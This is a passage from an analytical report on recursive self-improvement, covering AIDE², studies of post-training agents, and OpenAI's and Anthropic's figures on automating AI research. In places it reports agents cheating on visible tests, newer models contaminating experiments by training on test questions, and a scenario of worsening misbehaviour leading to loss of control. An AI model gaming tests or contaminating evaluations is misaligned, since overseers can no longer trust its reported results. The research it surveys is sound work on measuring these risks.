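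Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system adopted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. The final version divides its effort among five strategies, whereas the original always refined its best solution so far. It also reads short summaries instead of the full history of its work, which made its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter. On four outside benchmarks, it matched or beat the human-built agent. One was a weather-forecasting problem unlike any of the grading tasks.

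Srikanth and colleagues found that the final agent cheated less often than the original, even though selecting agents by score might reward cheating. They checked 38 cases in which agents wrote code for graphics chips, looking for gains on the visible test that didn't carry over to real training runs. The original agent's code showed such gains in 55% of cases, the final agent's in 32% and the human-built agent's in 39%.

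These gains look solid, but the eight-day run was less recursive than the paper's title suggests. Weco's human-built agent did all the rewriting, and none of the new versions replaced it. Progress didn't speed up either, since five of the seven successful rewrites came in the first half of the run.

Srikanth and colleagues tried the missing step separately, in what they call the "ignition test". They had the best agent from the first half do the rewriting in three new runs of 50 steps each, and the human-built agent do it in three other runs from the same starting point. The final grades averaged 0.780 with the new agent and 0.782 with the human-built one. The new agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built one, which would be a large gain if it held up. With only three runs on each side, Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive,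 and they say settling it would cost too much.

The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore shows that an improved agent can be a better improver than a weak agent. AIDE² hasn't shown that an improved agent can be a better improver than a strong one, which would have to happen repeatedly for broad recursive self-improvement.

### Agents that train models

Neither of those systems changed the underlying model. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that change the model through post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into one that follows instructions and solves problems. It analyses 1,338 attempts in which an agent had ten hours and one chip to raise a model's score on a benchmark.

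The agents were good at carrying out the work. They prepared data, repaired failed runs and improved on the raw models' scores in all seven benchmarks. The average score rose from 10.4% to 23.0%, according to Turing Post, an AI newsletter. But in about a third of the attempts, Lim and colleagues found no command that started training.

The agents also rarely changed their approach. They switched to a different training method, data source or sequence of stages between consecutive training runs in 74 of 3,557 cases (2.1%), and otherwise adjusted details. The approach they started with depended more on the agent than on the task. Anthropic's Claude Code mostly began by retraining the whole model, while OpenAI's Codex mostly began by retraining a small part of it.

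Lim and colleagues express the cost of this habit by splitting an agent's shortfall in two:

$V^* - V(\tau) = [V^* - V^*(s_1)] + [V^*(s_1) - V(\tau)]$

Here $V^*$ is the best score possible with any strategy, $V^*(s_1)$ is the best score possible with the agent's first strategy, and $V(\tau)$ is the score the agent gets. Suppose these are 80, 60 and 55. The agent has lost 20 points by choosing the wrong strategy and 5 by carrying it out imperfectly. If it never switches strategies, further work can recover only those 5 points.

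Lim and colleagues then tried to get an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to change its approach. They gave it a research journal, a library of training know-how and a second agent to review its results. With these, it closed 75.1% of the gap between the raw model and the version its makers had tuned, up from 48.6%. It followed all 22 of the reviewer's suggestions about execution but none of the 21 about strategy. When a person told it partway through to switch to a specific alternative, it scored higher on all three benchmarks than when it had continued on its own, by as much as 17.44 points. When told only to reconsider, it kept its plan every time.

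In these experiments, the agents could do most of what a junior researcher does except decide that the plan was wrong. Anthropic likewise reported that its models were weak at abandoning dead ends. A benchmark score alone therefore can't show how closed a loop is, because an agent may score well with a default strategy that happens to suit the task.

The evidence has limits. The follow-up experiments used one small model and three runs per setting, and the researchers chose when to step in and which alternative to suggest. A better route existed in those cases, but switching may not be right in general. Opus 4.6 is also no longer among the strongest models. The newer ones that Lim and colleagues tried, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, either gave erratic results or contaminated the experiment, for example by training on the test questions. A company that wants to remove people from the loop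 also has to solve the contamination problem, since it can't leave the judging to an agent that contaminates experiments.

### A lab with no people in it

Suppose a lab overcomes all these difficulties, and AI chooses the goals, runs the experiments, judges the results and trains each new model. The first model takes 12 months and makes research 40% faster. But each further improvement of the same size takes twice as much research as the one before. The second model then takes about 17 months (12 × 2 / 1.4), and the third more than 24.

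Each gain helps with the next one. Without the 40% speed-up, the second model would have taken 24 months. But the work grows faster than the lab's ability to do it, so progress slows, which is why full automation doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion. Someone who asked only the first three questions would call this the broad version, and would need the fourth to see that it isn't.

The lab is still an extreme case of narrow recursive self-improvement as long as it produces better models sooner than people would have. If the slowdown came only after the lab had reached superintelligence, its self-improvement would count as broad. An observer who saw only the first year couldn't tell which kind it was, because that depends on how hard later improvements turn out to be.

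### Other ways to draw the line

A forum post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, distinguishes "easy" from "hard" self-improvement. In the easy kind, AIs replace human researchers and develop better AI. In the hard kind, an AI changes its own design while keeping its memories and goals. The post's deliberately unrealistic example is a language model that swaps one type of internal component for another without losing anything it has learned.

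This pair doesn't match narrow and broad, because it concerns how an AI makes an improvement, whereas narrow and broad differ in what the improvements lead to. Easy self-improvement already requires AI to replace the researchers, which the narrow version doesn't. It could also lead to superintelligence, since Good's machines reach it by designing successors. One reply to the post called the whole thing a continuum and asked how far removed from the process people have to be before it counts. Another questioned whether creating a new version of oneself differs from creating a successor.

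Some people object to calling automated AI R&D "recursive self-improvement", because Yudkowsky had in mind an AI that rewrites its own code. An AI that does AI research mostly has to prepare data, adjust settings and run tests. They argue that using one name for both encourages people to apply Yudkowsky's conclusion about a sudden takeoff to a slower and messier process.

The objection is a good reason not to adopt Yudkowsky's conclusion without a new argument. It is less convincing as a rule for how to use the term, because automated research could also lead to an intelligence explosion if it kept producing better automated researchers. Whether that would happen depends on the answers to the third and fourth questions, and an AI's insight into its own code matters only if it changes those answers.

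Chen and colleagues offer the most systematic alternative. They sort systems by what each one improves (behaviour in use, the model's training, the evaluator that defines "better", or research itself) and by whether people review each change, audit the outcomes of an automatic process, or are not involved. The largest group, 393 of the 1,250 papers, deals with improvement during use, and 139 deal with automated research. In nearly all of them, people still audit the outcomes.

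These two scales correspond closely to the first two questions. Chen and colleagues also separate "bounded self-refinement", which improves a system against a fixed outside standard, from "open-ended" self-improvement, which also changes the standard or the method of improvement. By that test, AIDE²'s main run is bounded, because its grading and its outer agent never changed. The distinction is useful for safety, because a system that rewrites its own definition of "better" is hard to check. But open-endedness alone doesn't imply rising capability, since such a system might drift or get worse. The imaginary lab could be fully closed and open-ended and still slow down. The survey also relies on published papers, so it misses much of what the leading companies do internally.

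Some researchers avoid the confusion by saying what they mean by "recursive". *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that attacks a model, trains it to resist the attacks that worked, and repeats the process on the trained model. The paper describes the system as recursive in a "bounded, operational sense", because the search procedure and the tests stay the same and only the model changes. A reader can answer most of the four questions from that sentence.

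### "In the broadest sense"

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, told TIME that recursive self-improvement "in the broadest sense" is "not a future phenomenon" but a present one. The March 2026 Transformer newsletter *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* quotes him and cites TIME's report that Claude was writing 70% to 90% of the code Anthropic used to develop future models.

Hubinger's "broadest" sense of recursive self-improvement is the loosest definition, the one that the most cases satisfy. It is close to the narrow version and may be looser still, since the share of code written by AI doesn't show that better models arrive sooner. Hubinger is not saying that broad recursive self-improvement has arrived, which is a more demanding idea that no known system satisfies.

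A model can write most of a company's code and still be far from able to do its research. The same issue of Transformer reported that OpenAI's best model could solve only 8% of the tasks in a benchmark based on research and engineering bottlenecks at the company. The two figures come from different companies and measure different things, but both were current in March 2026, and only the first makes recursive self-improvement seem close.

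## OpenAI's goal: a research intern by 2026 and a researcher by 2028

OpenAI has set dates for automating its own research. In an October 2025 livestream about the company's plans, Sam Altman said it was plausible that OpenAI would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (OpenAI, 2025). He called this the core thrust of OpenAI's research programme, and added that the company had "set goals and missed them miserably before". On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the intern goal.

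Altman preferred this goal to AGI because the company could say what the goal meant. OpenAI has since defined the intern in one sentence, but without setting a threshold for success. It has described the researcher in several ways, which differ in how much work they leave to people.

### How OpenAI came to define the intern

In the livestream, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained the reasoning behind the dates. He measured progress by how long a person would need for the tasks that models can do, which he put at about five hours in October 2025. He expected this time to keep rising, partly because models could spend far more compute on each problem. An intern would use a lot of compute and "meaningfully accelerate our researchers". According to *The Gentle Singularity; the Fast Takeoff*, Altman added that it would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that run AI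 models.

OpenAI's researchers then began to describe the work such a system would do. That article quotes Łukasz Kaiser, who imagined giving Codex a fairly clear idea and telling it to make the idea run fast on 8 or 100 machines. Pachocki's standard, given in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026), was a system that could take on tasks "that would take a person a few days".

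In April, the host of the podcast Unsupervised Learning asked Pachocki what kind of work would show that OpenAI had reached its goal. In the episode, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026), Pachocki explained how an intern differs from a full researcher instead of naming a test. The difference, he said, is how long the system can work mostly on its own, or how specific its instructions have to be. He expected that year's systems to handle a particular idea for improving a model or running an evaluation, but not an instruction like "go solve alignment".

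In September, OpenAI defined the intern as a system that works under people's direction on clearly specified pieces of research, some of them big enough to keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days. This is close to what Pachocki said in the spring, so the company doesn't seem to have made the goal easier as the deadline approached. But the definition no longer requires the intern to speed up OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI believes agents are speeding up research, but it describes this as an impression that many of its staff share.

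The definition also leaves out how often the intern has to succeed and how much help it may have. A system could qualify whether it finished one in ten three-day tasks or nine in ten. OpenAI says it reached the goal "according to our measurements" but doesn't say which measurements counted or what level they had to reach, so nobody outside the company could have shown that it had missed the target.

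### A task that counts and one that doesn't

In the earlier example of filtering training data to make a model better at mathematics, a researcher might suspect that worked solutions with arithmetic mistakes make the model worse. She asks an agent to write a filter that removes them, train small models of three sizes on the filtered and unfiltered data, train each version from five random starting points, and report the scores on a particular test. Getting these 30 training runs to work might take a skilled person three days. This is intern work, because the researcher has supplied the idea, the comparison and the measure of success.

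Now suppose she asks the agent to find out why the company's models have stopped getting better at mathematics, and to fix it. The agent has to work out whether the problem is in the data, the training method or the test. It has to choose what to try first, abandon unpromising explanations, and judge when a result from a small model justifies an expensive trial on a large one. This is a researcher's work rather than an intern's, however long the agent can run, because nobody has said what the task consists of.

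The same project can require both abilities. Suppose the filter raises the smallest model's score by four points, the middle one's by two and the largest one's by half a point. An intern's task is done once it reports these numbers accurately. A researcher would notice that the gain may vanish at full scale and either drop the filter or find out why its effect fades.

Longer tasks aren't always more open-ended. A person may take only an hour to decide which of two projects should get the next thousand chips, but that decision requires more research judgement than months of moving well-documented software to a new kind of chip. A system could therefore become able to complete much longer tasks and still be no closer to choosing its own research.

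Pachocki said in the livestream that the 2028 system would deliver larger research projects autonomously. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Models had shown a little of this by April, when Pachocki said that GPT-5.2 Pro had produced some minor but quite impactful ideas. The Decoder reported that experiments that once took him a week of coding could be done by AI over a weekend, but he wouldn't let it "take the reins and design the whole thing".

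### The September figures

OpenAI published its evidence with the announcement. It uses "researcher" to mean anyone in its research organisation, including some people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Its data cover most but not all use of agents.

| Measure | Result | How OpenAI obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' working time | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in mid-August; less than one before June | Total running time of all agents, in eight-hour days, compared with total human labour |
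| Spending on agents | Over $600 a day for the median researcher; over $7,000 at the 90th percentile | Usage priced at the rates OpenAI charges outside developers |
| Agents in parallel | More researchers running four or more at once | Each person's daily peak, including agents that other agents started |
| Experiments | A record number per active experimenter in August | Tracking since January 2025 |
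| Type of work | Growth in every category since January, but very little high-level planning | Agents' output sorted by Epoch AI's list of research tasks |
| Success | Generally rising from January to July at several task lengths | An AI classifier judged tasks whose outcome it could establish |
| Human help | At least one intervention in over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks | Task records from the previous six months |

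The ratio of 3.1 attracted the most attention and is easy to misread. It measures how long agents run, but Kahn's article instead opens with the claim that they produce "more than three days of research output" for each day that people work. An agent that spends eight hours stuck on a bug adds a whole workday to the total, while one that fixes the bug in ten minutes adds almost nothing, so better agents could lower the ratio. The 3.1 workdays equal only 24.8 hours, about what one agent per researcher would supply by running day and night. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, the figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

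The total also doesn't show how widely use varies between people. In a group of 100 researchers with OpenAI's spending pattern, the top ten would together spend at least $70,000 a day, and the bottom fifty would together spend at most about $30,000. If running time follows spending, a minority of heavy users accounts for much of the 3.1.

According to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, OpenAI's chart shows the median researcher's spending rising from close to zero in February to about $150 a day in June and roughly $600 by late August. Most of the rise came after late July, when he guesses that staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, researchers may have used agents more because the agents had become more useful. But spending would also rise if the new model cost more to use or processed more text per task, even if researchers got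 no more done.

### Experiments, code and requests for help

The number of experiments is a more direct measure of research than hours or dollars, but its record high has two possible causes. OpenAI notes that experiments increased along with Codex use, and also that its available compute had grown significantly since 2025. Researchers with more chips can run more experiments even if their tools stay the same.

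A change in the kind of experiment could also have raised the August count. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted where researchers could run Astra, after early signs that its hacking abilities might be critical under the company's Preparedness Framework. In the training workloads that OpenAI analysed, the chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% the following week. Those assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, enough to make up about 85% of the drop. If experiments on the other models were smaller, researchers could have run more of them on the same number of chips. OpenAI doesn't say whether this happened.

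OpenAI also reports that researchers contribute code faster. It adds that the amount of code is easy to measure, but its relationship to research progress is uncertain. Code for an idea that fails counts as much as code for one that goes into the next model, and agents may write more code than a task needs.

Requests for help may be a better sign, though OpenAI presents them partly as anecdote. Researchers posted fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where they asked them instead. Attendance also fell at several teams' office hours for people with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers have little reason to stop asking for help unless they can get it elsewhere, and waiting for another team to fix something delays their work. So agents have probably reduced some of the delays in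 OpenAI's research, but these data don't show how much sooner a model arrives as a result.

### How much the agents do on their own

The success rates bear most directly on whether OpenAI has an intern, but they also depend on the most judgements. An AI classifier decides whether an agent succeeded, and OpenAI sorts tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. OpenAI also leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably removes many of the open-ended ones. Researchers choose what to delegate, so a rising success rate could partly mean that they have learned which tasks suit an agent. But they may also be delegating harder tasks as agents improve, in which case the rates understate the improvement.

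The figure on human help covers tasks of up to one working day, whereas the definition of an intern includes tasks of several days. Needing help doesn't disqualify the system, since an intern works under direction, but it affects how much time the system saves. OpenAI's category of "one or more" interventions includes both an agent that needs correcting once in an afternoon, which leaves the researcher free to do other work, and one that needs checking every twenty minutes, which doesn't.

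Three weeks after the announcement, Tejal Patwardhan, a research lead at OpenAI, gave a figure for a more demanding measure at the company's developer conference. According to Constantin (2026), in *We now have an AI research intern*, she said that models finished more than a third of day-long research tasks with no human help. It isn't clear whether those tasks came from everyday work or a test set.

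Her figure can be combined with the earlier one if both describe similar tasks. If agents finish 34 of every 100 day-long tasks unaided, and these make up less than half of their successes, they would succeed at more than 68 of every 100 in total. However, the two figures cover different periods, and a stronger model may have needed less help by late September.

A system with that record would be useful. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. The combined evidence makes it plausible that OpenAI has an AI research intern by its own definition. The case is weakest for tasks that take a skilled person several days, because OpenAI states no success rate for them.

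Agents still do little of the work that would make them researchers. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text they produce. This share may understate how much planning they do, because a decision to abandon a project can take one sentence, while the project's code can take thousands of lines. But it is consistent with OpenAI's own account, in which people set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

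### Activity and progress

OpenAI warns that research as a whole probably won't speed up as much as these measures suggest. As agents take over some of the work, the tasks that are hardest to automate fill more of the researchers' time and delay everything else. Compute may also become a tighter limit.

Suppose a project takes ten days: four of coding, three of waiting for chips, and three of deciding what to try and what the results mean. If agents cut the coding to one day, the project takes seven days, which makes it only about 1.4 times as fast even though coding is four times as fast. Waiting and deciding now take up 86% of the time, up from 60%, and even instant coding would save only one more day.

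OpenAI's September figures show that agents now take part in every phase of research, which clearly meets the first condition for narrow recursive self-improvement. The second condition is that better models arrive sooner, and for this OpenAI offers mainly the impression of its staff. None of the figures measures uplift or acceleration. OpenAI doesn't compare the same work with and without agents, or separate the agents' effect on model progress from the effect of additional chips.

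### A supervised researcher or "full RSI"

OpenAI usually describes its goal in narrow terms. In June, Altman and Pachocki wrote that by March 2028 AI may do "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research "in tandem with our own researchers", and that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous. In September, OpenAI said it wanted an automated researcher that works under human supervision, "enabling iterative improvements".

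Pachocki used a stronger phrase in October 2025, "fully automated AI researcher", and said in the same talk that superintelligence might be less than a decade away. If the 2028 milestone only requires AI to do a significant fraction of the research, OpenAI could reach it while every project still needed people. But a fully automated researcher as good as OpenAI's best staff would satisfy the first premise of the argument for an intelligence explosion, that AI comes to match the best human designers of AI.

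OpenAI also uses broader language in the September announcement. It presents its figures as a record of "progress toward RSI" and says it doesn't yet know how to get safely to "aligned, full RSI". It doesn't define full RSI or, as Willison noticed, spell out the initials. Journalists had to supply their own definitions, which differ much as the companies' do. The intern clearly falls short of Kahn's definition, in which AI builds the next models "with little human intervention". It may already meet the looser definition in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, which only requires AI to help develop more capable AI.

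In *An Alien Mind*, an essay OpenAI published the same day, Pachocki (2026) uses the term in both ways. He describes machine intelligence playing a growing part in its own development, which is a matter of degree and has already begun. But he also expects that the present speed of progress "could be sustained into recursive self-improvement", which suggests a stage still to come. He says OpenAI directs its research towards that stage because he sees no other way to remain at the frontier. The company has put less effort into mathematics research than it could, because it considers recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research more urgent.

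OpenAI's goal goes beyond using AI to save researchers' time. In April, Pachocki said that the quality of OpenAI's current models would soon strongly affect how fast it does research, and that this changed how to run a research organisation. Managers normally protect long-term work from the pressure to improve the next model. But if the next model will do much of the research, improving it quickly also helps the long-term work. OpenAI is therefore planning for gains that help produce further gains, which broad recursive self-improvement requires, although it has not shown that such gains would sustain themselves.

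Pachocki wants people to remain "a part of the continued improvement process". That could mean that people choose every project and judge every result, or that they only approve AI's proposals, which is the arrangement that worries Conitzer. In either case, OpenAI could say in March 2028 that it had reached its goal.

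## How Anthropic, Google DeepMind and start-ups state the goal

OpenAI's September announcement didn't define "full RSI", but Anthropic had defined recursive self-improvement three months earlier. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic used the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic said it hadn't reached this point and might never do so, but that such a system could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for.

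Anthropic's definition depends on who does the work, regardless of the results. A lab that ran without people would meet it even if each new model took longer to develop than the last and superintelligence never arrived. The term therefore describes complete loop closure, which is necessary but not sufficient for broad recursive self-improvement.

### Stages of autonomy and three futures

Anthropic puts agents that build and train models themselves at the end of a scale of growing autonomy, which it presents as the company's own history. From 2021 to 2023, staff wrote the code and documents themselves. Then chatbots produced short pieces of code, which staff copied into their editors. From 2025, coding agents wrote and edited whole files, and by June 2026 agents were running code and delegating hours of work to other agents. Anthropic dates the last stage "20XX".

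A second scale in the same account ranks tasks by how much the worker has to decide. A new employee might fix a broken export button, a more experienced one might find out why the network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior staff decide what a team should build next quarter. Anthropic says Claude can handle the first two kinds of task because it no longer needs people to supply the method, but it is still much worse than people at choosing the goal. OpenAI separates its intern from its researcher at nearly the same point on this scale.

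Anthropic then describes three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls. More compute and data might not produce research judgement, or chips and electricity might run short. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because every capability it can measure has kept improving along the same kind of curve. In March 2024, for example, its models succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take people four minutes. The length of such tasks rose to an hour and a half a year later, and to 12 hours a year after that. But Anthropic acknowledges that growth can look exponential until shortly before it flattens, so the curves so far are weak evidence about when they will flatten.

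In the second future, AI does most of the development while people still set research directions and judge results. Anthropic believes it is probably heading here, and imagines companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or more. Once Claude was writing more of the company's code, human review became the bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now also checks every proposed change. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its chat service.

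Anthropic argues that research would show "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never acquired good research judgement, because people could leave everything else to Claude and each direct far more work. The gain could be very large, but it is limited by the share of the work that people still do. If choosing directions is 5% of the work and Claude does the other 95% instantly, research becomes 20 times as fast and can't get any faster. For the acceleration to continue, the human share would have to keep shrinking, which would require Claude to develop better judgement.

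The third future is full recursive self-improvement. AI systems build their successors, and people mostly check what a "virtual lab" of AIs is doing. The pace depends on the supply of compute and the discovery of more efficient algorithms. Anthropic expects the self-improving model's abilities to exceed those of humans, so this future is effectively the broad version, though Anthropic doesn't call it that. Anthropic is least certain about alignment. Such models might solve the problem, or the occasional misbehaviour of today's models might worsen with each generation until people lost control. Even with full recursive self-improvement, Anthropic expects much of daily life to change more slowly than the lab. For example, finding out what a drug does over decades of use would still take decades, however intelligent the AI.

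Anthropic's account mostly treats full self-improvement as something a trend may bring about, though its subtitle, which refers to "our progress toward recursive self-improvement", makes it sound like a goal. The account sets no date for full self-improvement and says it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing down. Anthropic thus describes itself as practising the narrow version and forecasts the broad one, but doesn't quite say that it wants the broad one.

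### Eight times as much code

Anthropic supports its forecast with figures about its own work. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic's introduction instead uses 2021–2025 as the baseline. That would make the increase slightly more impressive, because output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to rise in 2025.

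Together, these two figures suggest that Claude writes more than 80% of the code. If an engineer now merges eight times as much code as before and Claude writes 80% of it, the remaining 20% is 1.6 times what an engineer used to merge in total. Engineers probably don't type more code than they did before they had agents. Anthropic says the remaining 20% includes some of Claude's code that it fails to attribute, as well as files that other software generated.

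Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what it implies for uplift. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, so the estimate is his own and not METR's. He starts from a standard economic model in which research output $Y$ depends on the amount of code, $q_n$, and the amount of everything else, $q_o$, such as thinking and interpreting results:

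$Y = q_n^{\beta} \, q_o^{1-\beta}$

Here $\beta$ is the share of time that researchers spent on code before AI. If code output grows by a factor $M$ and nothing else changes, uplift is

$U = M^{\beta}$

With half of researchers' time on code and eight times as much of it, uplift is $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8.

Extra code could be useless if researchers have no time to think about what to do with it, so Kwa varied how well code can substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers will use AI mainly to finish their coding sooner. They would then produce eight times as much code only if AI made coding about 23 times as fast, which would free enough time for other work to give an uplift of 2.75. If code is a very good substitute, researchers will spend nearly all their time coding, and coding need only be 4.2 times as fast to give an uplift of 3.07. The uplift is similar in both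 cases because the amount of code people choose to write gives some indication of how useful they find it.

That inference fails if people write code for other reasons. Kwa admits that coding with agents is fun, and that his colleagues now build things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other. AI may also use more lines for the same job. In an earlier METR trial, developers with AI wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines, though that estimate is very uncertain. Correcting for this reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. Uplift falls to about 2 after also accounting for AI speeding up important code less than unimportant code.

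But Kwa's model also leaves out any help AI gives with tasks other than coding. If those tasks went 1.3 times as fast, his first estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. He settles on a central estimate of about 2.5 and thinks uplift is probably above 2. This seems reasonable given the thin data, but Anthropic's average covers everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, and engineers who build products may have gained more or less than the researchers who improve models.

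### Four times as much output, by the staff's own estimate

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams to compare their output using Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, with what they would have produced without any AI. It asked them to consider only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude things like the dependency diagram. The median answer was about four times as much output with Mythos Preview.

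Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. Kwa recounts that developers in METR's trial believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. He attributes that partly to inexperience with AI, but Anthropic's staff are experienced with it. METR (2026) also found that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff was weak evidence because of its small sample, framing and coarse questions.

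The estimate is also hard to reconcile with what Anthropic says about acceleration. In April, the company said that AI was well short of doubling the overall pace of its progress, and it has estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it observes. Uplift has to be larger than acceleration because faster researchers still share the same chips. But in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety group Redwood Research doubts that the difference is so large and guesses that an uplift of about fivefold would double the pace.

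Kwa borrows a formula in which acceleration is uplift raised to the power 0.55 if compute stays the same, though the exponent is a guess. His uplift figure of 2.8 gives an acceleration of about 1.8, while the Anthropic staff's estimate of 4 gives 2.1, which is more than a doubling. If the formula is roughly right, either the staff overestimated their uplift, which ordinary optimism could explain, or the company underestimated its acceleration.

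### Experiments with a fixed goal

Anthropic gives each new model the same test, in which it must make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while the code still passes a set of checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

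Anthropic points out that the comparison between models is more informative than the number 52, because the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was. A frontier company's real training code has much less room for improvement. AlphaEvolve's better matrix routine, for instance, cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The test shows that models have become much better at one kind of engineering, but it is weak evidence of how much sooner the next Claude will be ready.

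A second experiment gave the agents more freedom. Their problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. The experiment has a floor, the strong model's result when it learns only from the weak one, and a ceiling, its result when it learns from correct answers. The score is the share of the gap between them that a method closes:

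$\text{share closed} = \dfrac{\text{result} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$

Two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling in about a week. A team of Claude agents, which proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with each other, closed 97%. If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, for example, the researchers would have reached 64.6 and the agents 79.4.

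The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, about ten times as long as two people work in a week, and used about $18,000 of compute, so the experiment doesn't compare people and agents hour for hour. That might not matter to a company, which can run hundreds of agents at once but can't easily hire hundreds of alignment researchers. The more serious limits are that the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, and that people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents could try many ideas and keep whatever worked because they had a reliable score to aim at, which most alignment problems don't have.

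Anthropic also measures its coding agent on everyday work, where tasks are less well defined. A Claude model judges whether the agent clearly succeeded in a session without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. In one such session, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting after another, found the obscure debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. This would normally have taken a person two or three days. The crash clearly needed fixing, so even this task did not require deciding what was worth working on.

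### Choosing the next step

Anthropic's most direct evidence on research judgement comes from its researchers' sessions with Claude between January and March 2026. The company picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour, such as following a wrong explanation for a crashed training run. It showed various models the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. It favoured Opus 4.5, from November 2025, 51% of the time and Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

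These results look better than they are because Anthropic selected only cases where it already knew the researcher's choice could have been improved. In those cases, a second colleague might also have beaten the researcher more than half the time. Anthropic therefore repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

A rough calculation shows what would have to be true for the model to have the better judgement overall. Suppose researchers go wrong at a share $p$ of all decisions, and the two win rates hold generally. The model beats the person more than half the time if

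$0.64p + 0.20(1 - p) > 0.5$

which requires $p$ to be above about 0.68. Researchers would have to go wrong at more than two decisions in three, and Anthropic's presumably don't.

The rise from 51% to 64% is more meaningful, since all the models were tested on the same moments. With 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. The test also covers only the next step in an investigation already under way. Choosing which investigation to start, or when to abandon one, may be a different skill, and Lim and colleagues found that their agents lacked it.

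### The work that Claude "leads"

In September 2026, Anthropic turned from individual tests to its research as a whole. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides up its compute. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, connects the proposal with Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call days earlier for a coordinated slowdown. Companies can't coordinate their pace unless each knows how fast the others are progressing, and compute is one of the easier inputs for an outsider to verify.

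The figure that drew the most attention was the 26% of Anthropic's model R&D that Claude now "leads". Wheatley describes the step from collaborating to leading as one in which AI takes over consequential decisions, including the direction of research. But according to the Associated Press, Anthropic counts Claude as leading when it can complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt", under human supervision. A person still writes the prompt, so the 26% is closer to the share of work Anthropic gives to an AI like OpenAI's intern than to the share of decisions it has handed over.

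Anthropic also said it would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of its own risk assessors, and METR examined its research from the inside for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Otherwise, outsiders know mostly what the companies choose to tell them. Researchers at Toner's centre at Georgetown warned in January that policymakers lacked reliable information about the automation of AI research and depended too much on voluntary disclosure, according to Axios. That October, *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME, presented a report on how companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic pursue self-improving AI as a rare look inside.

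### Google DeepMind's several routes

Google DeepMind is less likely to describe self-improvement as a single goal. Hassabis predicted in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was a few years away. In January 2026, he told Axios that Google was exploring whether models can "continue to learn out in the wild" after training, which is a different project from automating AI R&D.

Hassabis also said that AlphaZero's success in games may not carry over because "the real world is way messier, way more complicated than the game". AI research lies somewhere between the two. A computer can check whether a program runs faster, but nobody has written rules for deciding whether a new training method will still help at a hundred times the scale, or whether a model is safe.

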